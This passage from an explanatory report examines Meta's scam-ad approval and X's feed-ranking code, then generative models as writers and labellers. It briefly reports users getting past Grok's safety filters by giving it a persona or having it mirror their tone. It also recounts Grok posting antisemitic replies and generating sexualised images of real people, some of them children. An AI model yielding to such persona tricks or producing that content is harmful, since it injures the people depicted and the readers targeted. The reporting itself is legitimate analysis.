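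Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz tested the arrangement in November 2025. He rented accounts through resellers, told them he meant to break Meta's rules, and submitted ads promising a return of 10% a week. The ads began to go live within 20 minutes and reached more than 20,000 users. In an earlier test on an ordinary account, Meta had immediately removed the ads its systems flagged. Meta may have used the same classifiers in both tests, with the outcome depending on who had opened the account.

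In May 2025 Meta's staff sampled Chinese ads and found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of violating ads in a month. More than 75% of that spending came from accounts with the agency protections. Asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, one employee told a colleague no, because "the revenue impact is too high". Meta told Reuters that the figures were not final and that it had removed dozens of accounts. It also said that over 18 months it had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners, usually before anyone saw them. In *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025), Rob Leathern, who used to run business integrity at Meta, suggested measuring each agency's violation rate and dropping the agencies with the highest rates.

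### Verification, and what has happened since

The main alternative to a better fraud score is to verify every advertiser's identity. Meta estimated that this would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue from advertisers it would have to block. Taiwan ordered platforms to verify all advertisers and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's tests in markets that required verification found that scam ads fell immediately by up to 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry reported a 96% fall in investment scam ads over a year, but it had also started scanning ads with its own AI system and set up a portal for reports, so the fall can't be attributed to verification alone.

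When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its ad auction redirected the advertiser's money to showing the same ads in the other countries the advertiser had targeted. The block and the delivery system both worked as intended, but part of the harm shifted to people in countries with weaker rules. Stone said that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other tools.

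In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. The remaining 10% would come from low-risk businesses, such as a local ice cream shop. When The Record asked why the goal was not 100%, the company said that verification works best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach". How much the change helps depends on whether Meta can tell which advertisers are low-risk without verifying them. Meta had over $200 billion in sales in 2025, nearly all from ads, so 10% is about $20 billion, more than the $16 billion it had projected from scams and banned goods in 2024.

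In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission preliminarily faults Meta for failing to detect fake accounts created to post scam ads in bulk and for giving users poor tools to report them. The Commission wants Meta to know who is behind its ads, exchange warnings with banks and train its human reviewers better. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide revenue, or over $12 billion on 2025 figures, compared with the $1 billion Meta had expected. According to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in the past year.

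In the United States, Santa Clara County sued Meta in May, alleging that it knowingly profits from scam ads. Meta answered that the suit relies on a Reuters report that "distorts our motives", according to *Santa Clara County is suing Meta* (Wagner, 2026). In October, Rhode Island became the first state to sue, according to the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*. Both cases draw on Reuters' figures, so they don't independently confirm them. The Commission's findings carry more weight here because it also used complaints from national regulators and Meta's replies to its own questions. A Frankfurt court went further in September by treating the ad auction and feed ranking as control over the ads, according to *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad* (Rijo, 2026).

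### Apps and marketplace listings

The two thresholds help explain why other approval systems rely on people to different degrees. A bad app can do a lot of damage, since millions of people may install it and give it access to their phones. If approving a harmful app costs 20,000 and a review costs 50, automatic approval is worthwhile only when the probability of harm is below 0.0025. Few scores are reliable at probabilities that low, and Apple and Google both combine automated scans with human reviewers. For a second-hand bicycle, where a bad listing might cost a buyer 100 and a review costs 2, the engine can approve any listing with a probability below 0.02.

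Fraudulent listings are also hard to deter through price, because a free listing doesn't enter an auction where a penalty bid could apply. Meta groups fraudulent free ads on Facebook Marketplace with fake dating profiles and other unpaid fraud as "organic" scams, none of which a penalty bid can discourage. In December 2024, its staff estimated that users encountered 22 billion organic scam attempts a day, compared with 15 billion scam ads.

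Approval also covers only what the reviewer or scanner saw. An app can load new content from its developer's server after approval, and a scammer can replace the page that an approved ad links to. The applicant knows roughly when the first check happens, so can wait until it is over to make such changes. The platform can recheck items later, but each recheck costs money.

### Approving changes to the platform

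In 2025 Meta began to apply the same approach to its own products. For years, teams of reviewers had assessed whether new features might violate privacy, harm children or spread misleading content. Connecticut Public's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal* (2025) reports that NPR obtained internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. The plan covered important updates to Meta's algorithms, new safety features and changes to how people share content. An approval engine would therefore approve changes to the classifiers and rankers described in this report.

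A product team at Meta fills in a questionnaire and gets an "instant decision", according to TipRanks. The decision lists the risks the AI has identified and the requirements the feature must meet before launch. The documents also mention youth risk and AI safety as areas for automation. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and keep human experts for "novel and complex issues". The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection* adds that products in the EU would keep a separate review process.

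Meta's reasons for automating risk assessments were speed and simpler decisions. There is a good case for automation, because a large platform makes many small changes, and a reviewer who sees hundreds of harmless forms may stop reading them carefully. A former executive told reporters that the change would create higher risks (TechRepublic, *Meta's Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, 'Creating Higher Risks' Says Former Exec*, 2025). EPIC, an American privacy group, argues that AI can't accurately assess risks that depend on how people will use a product. A 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission also requires Meta to review its products for privacy risks (Ha, *Meta plans to automate many of its product risk assessments*, 2025).

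A simple calculation supports some of the concern about automatic approval. If a harmful change would cost $10 million and a human review $20,000, automatic approval makes sense only when the chance of harm is below 0.2%. Meta would need about 1,500 similar changes, none of them harmful, to show with 95% confidence that the chance is that low (the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of changes). It may have that many for small design changes, but is unlikely to for a new way of recommending accounts to teenagers.

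Another problem is that the team that wants to launch the feature fills in the questionnaire, and even honest answers can omit risks. If nobody on the team has thought about how a stalker might use a location feature, the answers won't mention stalkers, and the system may classify the feature as low-risk. A human reviewer might miss this too, but could ask a question that isn't on the form.

### Why wrongful approvals stay hidden

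An honest business that is blocked from advertising will notice within a day and has every reason to complain. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes how people who lose their accounts by mistake also complain, even when another AI system handles the appeal. When an ad is wrongly approved, the applicant has no reason to complain. The mistake is discovered only after the ad does harm, and only if the victim realises what happened, reports it and gets an answer.

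A platform's records of its mistakes are distorted when it learns of more wrongful refusals than wrongful approvals. For example, an approval engine might wrongly refuse 500 honest advertisers and wrongly approve 500 fraudsters. If 60% of the honest advertisers complain successfully, the platform learns of 300 wrongful refusals. If victims' reports lead it to 10% of the fraudsters, it learns of 50 wrongful approvals. Its records then show six wrongful refusals for every wrongful approval, although the real numbers are equal. A team that sets the refusal threshold from those records will raise it and let in more fraud.

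Platforms can also fail to act on reports from victims. Meta's staff estimated in 2023 that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports. In one case, somebody took over a Canadian air force recruiter's Facebook account and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scam. The recruiter estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports before it took the account down, by which time at least five of her colleagues had lost money. These cases involved messages and posts, which don't go through ad approval, but a platform that relies on reports to find bad ads depends on the same kind of information.

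For the same reason, Meta's evidence of progress is hard to interpret. Stone told Reuters that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The drop could mean that there were fewer scams, that the remaining ones were more convincing, or that people had given up reporting them. The Commission's criticism of Meta's reporting tools makes the last explanation more plausible.

Outsiders can search for wrongly approved ads in Meta's Ad Library, a public database of its ads. In 2024, when Japanese regulators were doing this, Meta's staff found out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan searched for. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam ads that came up, to make them "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". In the last week they found fewer than 100 scam ads, and none on the last four days. Stone said this was not misleading, because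 Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. The removals protected some users, but the search results no longer gave a fair picture of the ads that nobody had searched for.

Reviewing a random sample of approved ads would show roughly what share are scams. If reviewers checked 2,000 ads and 1% were scams, they would find about 20, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. The sample should give more weight to ads shown more often, because one scam seen by a million people matters more than a hundred that nobody saw. If each review costs 2 units of currency and each bad ad approved costs 200, checking the sample would cost 4,000, the same as approving 20 bad ads.

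## Ranking and recommendation: how a feed is assembled

Approval only makes an item eligible to be shown. The recommender and the ranker then determine who sees it, and most platforms keep the details of both secret. The main exception is X, formerly Twitter, which has published code for its "For You" feed. That feed mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

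X first released part of its code in 2023. In January 2026 it published the code for a newer system, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised to publish the code again every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X released updates in May and on August 13. The documentation that X (2026) published in May describes the feed's structure but omits the weights in its ranking formula. The August code includes them, though X has since changed some.

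Suppose a cyclist posts a photo of a closed bridge and complains that the council took three months to put up a sign. When one of her followers and a stranger who lives nearby open X, the post can reach each of them by a different route.

### Finding candidates

X keeps recent posts in memory, in a store called Thunder, and looks up the ones from accounts the user follows.

To find posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, X mainly uses a "two-tower" model called Phoenix. One tower is a neural network that converts the user's details and past activity into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The other tower does the same for each post. The system multiplies each number in the user's list by the matching number in the post's list, then adds up the results. The posts with the highest totals become candidates for the user's feed.

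If each list had only two numbers, the stranger's might be (0.9, 0.2) and the bridge post's (0.8, 0.1). The score would be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A post about a film star at (0.1, 0.7) would score 0.23 and probably not be selected. Real embeddings are much longer. The small demonstration model that X released in May uses 256 numbers per list. The numbers in real embeddings also don't stand for simple traits like "likes cycling".

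This method is fast because X can compute the embeddings of posts in advance. When the stranger opens the app, the system only has to compute his embedding and run a quick search. But that embedding reduces everything the system has learned about him to one list of numbers, so the search may find plenty of posts about cycling and miss the one about a bridge he crosses every day.

The two routes together produce a few thousand candidates, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code by a blogger who used AI to read it. Filters then drop duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts containing words the user has muted, and anything from an author the user has blocked or muted. These filters apply yes-or-no rules, so their mistakes are unusually easy to recognise. For example, if the stranger has muted the word "council" and the bridge post still appears,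 something has gone wrong.

### Predicting what each viewer will do

The remaining posts go to the ranker, a transformer adapted from Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI. A transformer is the type of neural network used in most chatbots. The ranker uses a user's past likes, replies and other activity to estimate how likely they are to take each of a set of actions on a candidate post. The May documentation lists 15 actions, including liking the post, replying, following or muting its author, and reporting the post. The August code makes about 60 predictions, including some amounts, such as how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post.

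X says it has removed every hand-written feature from this model. The model therefore has to learn any pattern, such as local readers being interested in local posts, from what people did in the past.

The model scores each post independently of the other candidates, so the bridge post gets the same score for the same user whether it competes with cat videos or with five other complaints about the bridge. This makes scores easier to check and lets X reuse them. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that X can store a user's scored posts for three minutes, so someone who taps "not interested" and refreshes straight away may get posts that the model scored before the tap. The drawback is that six posts about one bridge can all get high scores, and later steps have to deal with the repetition.

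### The weighted sum

X combines the predictions with a weighted sum, the structure that Thorburn and colleagues found in other feeds:

score = Σ wᵢ × Pr(actionᵢ),

where Pr(actionᵢ) is the probability that this user takes action i, and wᵢ is the weight that X gives to that action. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists the main weights in the August code:

| Predicted action | Weight |
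|---|---|
| Copy the link to share it | 20 |
| Reply, quote or send by direct message | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 |
| Open a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

Social Media Today, relaying an analysis by Business Insider, gives the same figures after rounding.

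Say the model gives the follower a 0.10 probability of liking the bridge post, 0.02 of replying and 0.0001 of reporting it. Ignoring the other actions, the score is

0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.02 − 234 × 0.0001 = 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.0234 ≈ 0.127.

If the predicted probability of a report were 0.0005, the last term would be 0.117 and the score would fall to 0.033. A 1 in 2,000 chance of a report would thus reduce the post's score by about three-quarters. At about 1 in 1,560, the score would reach zero.

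The weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will do something, and the formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post already has. Soon after the August release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note to the code the next day to correct this. X says reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so they would hardly affect the score without a large weight. In the first calculation above, the report term is about half the size of the like term, even though its weight is 468 times as large.

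So the weights don't rank actions by how much X cares about them. A mute has nearly twice the weight of a block, but that could be because people mute less often.

The note also makes organised mass reporting look less powerful. According to Antipov, a report affects ranking only if the post appeared in the reporter's home feed, and then mostly for people who behave like the reporter. If a group opens the bridge post through a chat link and reports it together, the post's ranking shouldn't change much. The reports could still have other effects, such as prompting a moderator to look at the post.

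X adjusts the weights often. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from early December 2026, Mick says that a like is now worth 0.708 and that "not interested" has gone from −43.2 to −55.72 in four steps. He presents this as a harsher penalty, but a single weight means little without the others. The penalty has grown relative to copying a link, which is still worth 20. Since August, however, it has shrunk from 86 likes to 79, because the weight of a like rose faster.

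### Adjustments after the sum

If the formula gives a post a negative score, X converts it to a score in a narrow band just above zero, keeping the worst posts at the bottom in the same order. This also ensures that later discounts lower a post's score, because multiplying a negative score by 0.75 would raise it and move the post up.

X then reduces the scores of repeated authors. The multiplier for an author's nth post in one feed is

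0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹,

which gives 1 for the first post, 0.625 for the second and 0.44 for the third, and never falls below 0.25. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow are also multiplied by 0.75. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the same discount applies to replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow.

If the model had made the same predictions for the stranger as for the follower, the bridge post would score 0.127 for the follower and 0.095 for the stranger. If the cyclist already had a higher-scoring post in the stranger's feed, the stranger's score would drop to 0.059. Since the predictions are the same in all three cases, the differences come entirely from rules that people wrote.

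Other rules move posts up. In the August code, a recent post could move up to around 15th or 16th place if its author had fewer than 1,000 followers and it had been shown fewer than 1,000 times. When two users follow each other and one writes an original post, the reply weight for the other is 20 instead of 5. With the probabilities above, that alone raises the bridge post's score from 0.127 to 0.427.

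In a final step, X spreads out similar posts near the top of the list, such as the six complaints about one bridge. X gives up a little predicted engagement to do this.

### The last filter and the ads

X selects the 50 posts with the highest scores but shows only about 35. The rest are spares, because the main check for rule-breaking comes after ranking and some posts will fail it. That check uses labels for spam, violence, hate and so on, many of which come from a separate Grok-based service. It can allow a post, put it behind a warning or drop it.

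The check is stricter for posts from authors the user doesn't follow. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 checks that apply only to these posts. One relies on a spam classifier that X has set to catch as much spam as possible, even though this produces more false positives. The difference is sensible because hiding a post from someone who follows the author is worse than failing to recommend it to someone who doesn't.

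The cyclist, however, would find a mistake here hard to detect. If the classifier wrongly labels her post as spam, her followers still see and like it, but the stranger never sees it. She would notice only that new readers had stopped arriving, which could also mean that strangers found the post dull. X is testing a tool that shows some users the labels on their posts.

Advertisements are added last and can change the order again. The ad system identifies posts that advertisers are happy to appear beside and places ads next to them, which may mean moving ordinary posts from the positions the ranker gave them. The bridge post might end up lower, even though its score is unchanged, because a car advertiser wouldn't want to appear beside it.

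### Why an order is an action

Ranking itself doesn't remove the bridge post from X, and anyone can still find it on the cyclist's profile. But a feed has a limited number of places, and people look at the top ones most, so a user is unlikely to see a post ranked 300th for them.

The limit also means that a post can rise only if another falls. Doubling every score would leave the order unchanged, but if X doubles only the weight for replies, posts that provoke arguments rise, and a photographer whose pictures get likes but few replies loses readers without having done anything differently. X hasn't made a decision about her pictures in particular, so she has none to appeal. The same is true of a shop that slips from the first page of a marketplace's results to the third.

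Reordering a feed can also affect the people who read it. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) tested this by moving posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or to democratic norms up or down in people's feeds on X. Participants who saw fewer of these posts rated their anger about 5 points lower and their sadness about 4 points lower while using the feed. Those who saw more reported increases of similar size. These changes in mood had disappeared by the end of the experiment. Participants opened the app about as often as before.

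### Judging an order

A moderator can compare a removed post with the rule it supposedly broke. There is seldom a comparable standard for the order of posts in a feed, so nobody can say that ranking the bridge post ninth instead of fourth was a mistake.

The platform can check whether the model's predictions are calibrated across many showings, though rare actions need far more data than common ones. Over 2,000 showings, a report probability of 0.0001 gives an average of 0.2 reports and a probability of 0.0005 gives an average of one, which are hard to tell apart. Over 100,000 showings, the averages are 10 and 50. Showing one post to one user can't reveal which estimate was right, although the post scores either 0.127 or 0.033 depending on which one is used.

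The company running the platform chooses the weights, so even perfect predictions wouldn't determine the order of posts on their own. Data can show how often people reply, but whether a reply should count for 5 or 2 depends on what the company wants the feed to achieve.

Errors in ranking tend to show up as patterns across many users. In July 2026 X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said that data on mutual follows had been missing from the algorithm. As a result, people saw less of their friends in their replies, which felt "more like a battleground with people you don't recognize", according to Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026). A user might have felt that something was off, but could not have proved that any single reply was in the wrong place.

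The other way to judge a feed's order is to run an experiment. The platform or an outsider gives one random group of users a different feed from another, then compares the two groups.

### The 2023 experiment on X

The strongest independent experiment on X's feed was reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026). In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov and paid them to stay on one version of the feed for about seven weeks. Half got the algorithmic feed, and half got the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

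Before the experiment, 76% of the participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. With random assignment, the experiment could therefore measure the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

Switching on the algorithmic feed changed some political opinions. People who moved to it were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (25.2% against 19.6%), and 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The switch didn't change which party people supported or how much warmer they felt towards their own party than towards the other (affective polarisation).

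Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes. This group was about three times as large as the other, so a shortage of participants doesn't explain the result.

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is whom people follow. The algorithm showed more conservative posts and activists, and fewer posts from traditional news outlets. Among people who had switched it on, 11.7% followed at least one of the conservative accounts the researchers tracked, compared with 8.0% of those who hadn't. Someone who starts following an activist because of the algorithm will keep seeing that activist's posts in a chronological feed.

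Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) says the algorithm's effects persist after users return to a chronological feed, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The researchers assigned each person to a feed only once, so nobody had the algorithm switched on and then off again. The evidence for persistence comes from people who had already been using the algorithm, often for an unknown length of time. These people may also differ from the chronological users, who had opted out of the default feed. One of the experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) points out that unmeasured traits could influence both that choice and how people respond to the algorithm.

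The effects were small. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*) that they ranged from 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations. A shift of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Widmer added that this took only seven weeks, while many people have used such feeds for years. The effect could grow with longer use, but it could just as well level off. The estimates are also imprecise. The 4.7-point shift in priorities could be as low as 0.7 or as high as 8.7.

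The experiment also covered only one country, in the summer of 2023, and X has since replaced the ranker it tested. At the time, Musk had owned the platform for less than a year and had not yet endorsed Trump. The results show that a feed algorithm can shift opinions, but not whether today's For You feed does so, or in which direction.

The results also don't show which component was responsible. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic one added posts from strangers and changed the order, so the effect on opinions could have come from the recommender, the ranker or both. The effect could also have occurred without any political intention on X's part. If conservative posts attracted more replies that summer, a formula that rewards replies would have favoured them.

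### Why earlier experiments found less

The best-known earlier evidence suggested the opposite. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. Those users saw quite different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their attitudes and polarisation didn't detectably change.

The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. Meta's users were already on the algorithmic feed, so that experiment tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off, which had no effect in the X study either. The Meta study couldn't have detected any influence the algorithm had on people years earlier. It may also be that Facebook's algorithm never had much influence. Finding out would require Facebook users who hadn't been exposed to it, and there are probably very few.

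Twitter ran a much larger experiment, keeping a control group of nearly two million daily active accounts on a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used it to measure whose posts the algorithm spread. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. This was before Musk bought the company, which makes it harder to attribute the tilt to him alone. The study did not measure whether seeing these posts changed what people believed.

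### How a recommender reinforces its own choices

A recommender learns from what people click on, but people can only click on what it has shown them. In an invented example, a user likes cycling and cooking equally and clicks on 10% of posts about each. By chance, her feed starts with 60 cycling posts and 40 cooking posts, so she clicks on six about cycling and four about cooking.

A user who likes cycling and cooking equally may still give cycling 60% of her clicks if it fills 60% of her feed. If the system treats clicks as a measure of interest and divides the next feed in the same proportion, cycling keeps its 60% share indefinitely. Most systems favour the leading topic more strongly, because they fill the top places with the highest-scoring items. If each topic's share is instead proportional to the square of its clicks, cycling's share rises from 60% to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. After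 those three rounds, her record looks like that of someone with little interest in cooking.

Dividing clicks by showings fixes this version of the problem, since the rate is 10% for both subjects. X's ranker predicts probabilities, so it has some protection. But once cooking has disappeared from the feed, there are no new showings to calculate a rate from, so the system can't correct a wrong estimate. X's two-tower search is also exposed, because it retrieves posts that match a user's past activity, and much of that activity was a response to earlier recommendations.

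The usual remedy is to reserve a few places in the feed for posts whose predicted engagement is uncertain. X does this to some extent by boosting little-known authors. The platform loses some engagement each time, because most of these posts will do worse than the ones they displace.

A loop can also form among many users when the system recommends to each person what similar people liked. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) modelled the effect of replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed. Engagement fell on average but spread more evenly over the accounts people already followed, instead of concentrating on those that similar users favoured. This result comes from a model, not from real users, but it fits how such recommenders work.

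Clicks and replies can also be a poor guide to what people want, even when the system counts them correctly. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked 715 X users about their personal values and compared the posts in their two feeds. The For You feed was more likely to amplify posts that went against a user's values than posts that didn't. Ziv Epstein, who led the study, and his colleagues say that people often engage with posts because they disagree with them, and that the platform treats this engagement as a sign that they want more.

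The weights help explain this, because an angry reply and a friendly one both count as a reply, with a weight of 5. A user infuriated by a post may be more likely to mute its author, which lowers the score, but many people argue with a post without muting the author. The study compared feeds at one point in time, so it doesn't show that a feed drifts further from a user's values the longer they use X.

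Critics call a feed that keeps narrowing towards one kind of material a "rabbit hole". In November 2026 the European Commission made a preliminary finding about rabbit holes on TikTok. As with Meta's scam ads, this is not a final decision. A user's viewing history is weak evidence for either side in such a case. A teenager may have watched 200 videos about extreme dieting because she wanted them or because the recommender offered little else. To find out which, somebody would have to give similar users a wider selection at random and see what they chose.

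## Generative models as writers, labellers and judges

Suppose someone replies to the cyclist's bridge post and tags Grok, X's chatbot, to ask whether the council really took three months to put up a sign. Grok's answer appears publicly under the post. Another model checks the replies for spam. If a councillor reports the post as harassment, a third model may compare it with X's rules and draft a decision.

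A generative model can serve as a writer, a labeller or a judge. A writer produces what users see. A labeller attaches a topic, a spam flag or a safety label that other components use. A judge applies a written policy to a case and explains the result.

### Writers

Text written by a generative model takes effect when it is published. An advertiser can read AI-written copy before submitting it, and the ad then goes through review. But a chatbot's public reply or an AI-written summary above search results usually reaches readers without anyone checking it.

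When generative models write, their typical error is an invented fact in fluent prose. In 2026 a Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. Techdirt reports that the summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps. The court found that the model had confused the publishers with other companies and drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. Checking each claim against those sources could have caught this error, but not one that was already in a source.

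People rely on these answers. *@grokSet* (2026), a dataset of more than a million posts involving Grok on X, shows that users often ask it to settle arguments about elections, wars and social controversies. Grok's replies attract fewer likes and replies than human posts in the same threads, so a wrong answer may not spread far, but the person who asked may still believe it. Users also got around its safety filters by giving it a persona or having it mirror their tone.

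Companies commonly screen both the request and the answer with a moderation classifier. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a service that scores the two together. The main model writes its answer as normal, and the developer decides what to do with the scores. OpenAI advises against blocking automatically, since even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. If an app displays an answer word by word, the scores arrive only after the user has seen all of it.

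A low score can also mean that no check took place. OpenAI's classifier checks only text for sexual content involving minors, so an image sent without text gets a score of 0 in that category. A separate field shows that the category didn't apply to the image, but a system that uses only the score would let the image through.

None of this screening detects false statements. For those, a company can have people check a random sample of answers against their sources.

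A writer's behaviour also depends on its prompt, the instructions that the operator puts before the user's request. Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, publishes the prompts for the Grok assistant and the bot that replies on X. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies, and the company partly blamed a line in the prompt that encouraged Grok to offend "politically correct" people. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this line was missing from the prompts' published history. The company was updating the published prompts by hand, so they could differ from the ones in use.

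### The Grok images

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photo of a real person and ask it to undress them or put them in a sexualised pose. Some of the photos were of children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok generated at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images that spread on X.

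Musk joined in early on, asking Grok to put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini and calling the result "perfect", according to Techdirt. As criticism grew, X's Safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). X then limited image generation to paying subscribers, and in mid-January it said it had stopped Grok from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

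Police have since arrested several people for using Grok to make child abuse images, in some cases after X reported them. A number of people are suing xAI over the images, and in July 2026 the company sued a user.

Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X in January 2026 and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. The European Commission began its own investigation on January 26. In October, Ofcom published an update on the Grok case and a review of how X handles reports of hate and terrorist content. Ofcom remained concerned about that content, although X had improved its response, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December. Vergnolle argues that the DSA's existing duties on systemic risk should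 have helped prevent the scandal.

X's early warning put the responsibility on the people typing the requests. But Grok made the images and its account posted them, so X could have checked both the request and the finished picture before anyone saw it. Checking requests alone is weak because users can reword them. Checking pictures requires judging whether the person is real and how old they look, which a classifier will sometimes get wrong. Blocking this kind of edit altogether avoids some of those judgements but also blocks some harmless requests. X's feed filter can't replace these measures because it runs after the image has been made, when it may already be circulating elsewhere.

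### Labellers: X's Grox service

Many of X's labels come from a service called Grox, and X published code for it in May 2026. X says Grox's tasks include spam detection, sorting posts into categories and policy enforcement. Bessi (2026), in *xAI*, explains that X keeps Grox separate from the ranker because a model trained to predict likes can't be relied on to recognise spam or a rule violation. Grox processes images, transcribes the speech in videos and writes its results to a shared data store. A label has no effect until another component reads it. One of Grox's tasks checks whether posts look like a "banger", or likely hit.

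Despite its name, Grox may use other models as well as Grok. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled*, a close reading of the August code, found that the check for coordinated spam refers to Gemma, a family of open models from Google. The part of the service that scores replies uses small versions of Grok.

The coordinated spam check works as follows:

1. A filter decides whether to examine a reply at all. It skips threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, replies from government accounts and accounts with a high internal reputation score, and Grok's own replies.
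2. A language model reads the thread and lists the posts that look like coordinated spam.
3. Fixed rules discard the result if the newest reply isn't on the list, if the thread's author has already replied to that account, or if the list contains only one post.
4. If the result survives, X gives the flagged posts a ranking score of zero and attaches a label that can limit their reach.

The model's output is therefore only a proposal, and ordinary code makes the decision. This probably prevents many false positives, since a single angry reply can't count as coordinated spam, whatever the model outputs. Accounts with government badges or high reputation scores are exempt from the label, but some of their replies can still get the zero score. In those cases, X's new tool for showing users their labels would show no label.

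X has not published the prompts that tell Grox's models what to look for. A comment in the code says they were left out "to reduce gameability", which is a reasonable concern because a spammer who knew the exact wording could word posts to avoid detection. But without the prompts, outsiders can check the fixed rules but not what the model counts as coordination. A few instructions, including one never to flag the post that started the thread, are public because they appear elsewhere in the code.

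The harm from a wrong label depends on which component uses it. In late 2026, X began looking up labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, according to Mick, who reads each release with the help of an AI model. X says that predicted replies don't count towards the ranking of a post labelled as reply bait. Mick thinks this is already in force but couldn't confirm it, because one switch isn't in the public code.

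If the cyclist ended her post with "Has anyone else been stuck here?", a labeller might mistake the question for bait. With the August weights and the earlier probabilities, replies contributed 0.10 of the post's score of 0.127 for her follower. Without that contribution, the score would fall by almost 80%, to 0.027, even though the ranker's predictions would be the same.

Labels can also be unstable, because a language model may label the same post differently on different runs. If a model calls a borderline reply spam in 60% of runs, two identical replies will get different labels 48% of the time. The platform can measure how common this is by running a sample of posts ten times each, and have a person review the posts whose labels keep changing. Repeated runs don't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, so the platform also needs to compare some stable labels with human ones.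 It should repeat both tests after each model update. OpenAI warns that updates to its moderation model may require developers to recalibrate any policy based on the model's scores.

### Grok's scores for advertisers

X also uses Grok to reassure advertisers. In March 2026, Adweek obtained a sales document in which X says Grok scores posts for "brand suitability" before ads appear next to them. According to PPC Land, ads among replies run only under posts that Grok has reviewed, and ads on profiles run only on profiles that Grok has fully vetted.

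Bessi describes how a risk rating affects the feed. Each post gets a rating of low, medium or high, probably based on labels from Grox. X won't place an ad directly above or below a medium-risk post. A post that quotes another gets the worse of the two ratings. This stops people from making an abusive post look safe by quoting it, but a post that quotes abuse to criticise it gets the same rating as the abuse. If the system can't look up the quoted post's labels, it assumes medium risk.

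The sales document gives an average brand safety score above 99.99% for avoiding clearly harmful content, and a suitability score above 97% for avoiding content that individual advertisers don't want beside their ads. The figures come from X and two measurement companies, Integral Ad Science and DoubleVerify. They don't show how much Grok has helped, because tests in January 2023 had already found more than 99% of ads next to acceptable content. They also leave out false positives, so a system could get a perfect score while rating many harmless posts as risky.

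### Judges

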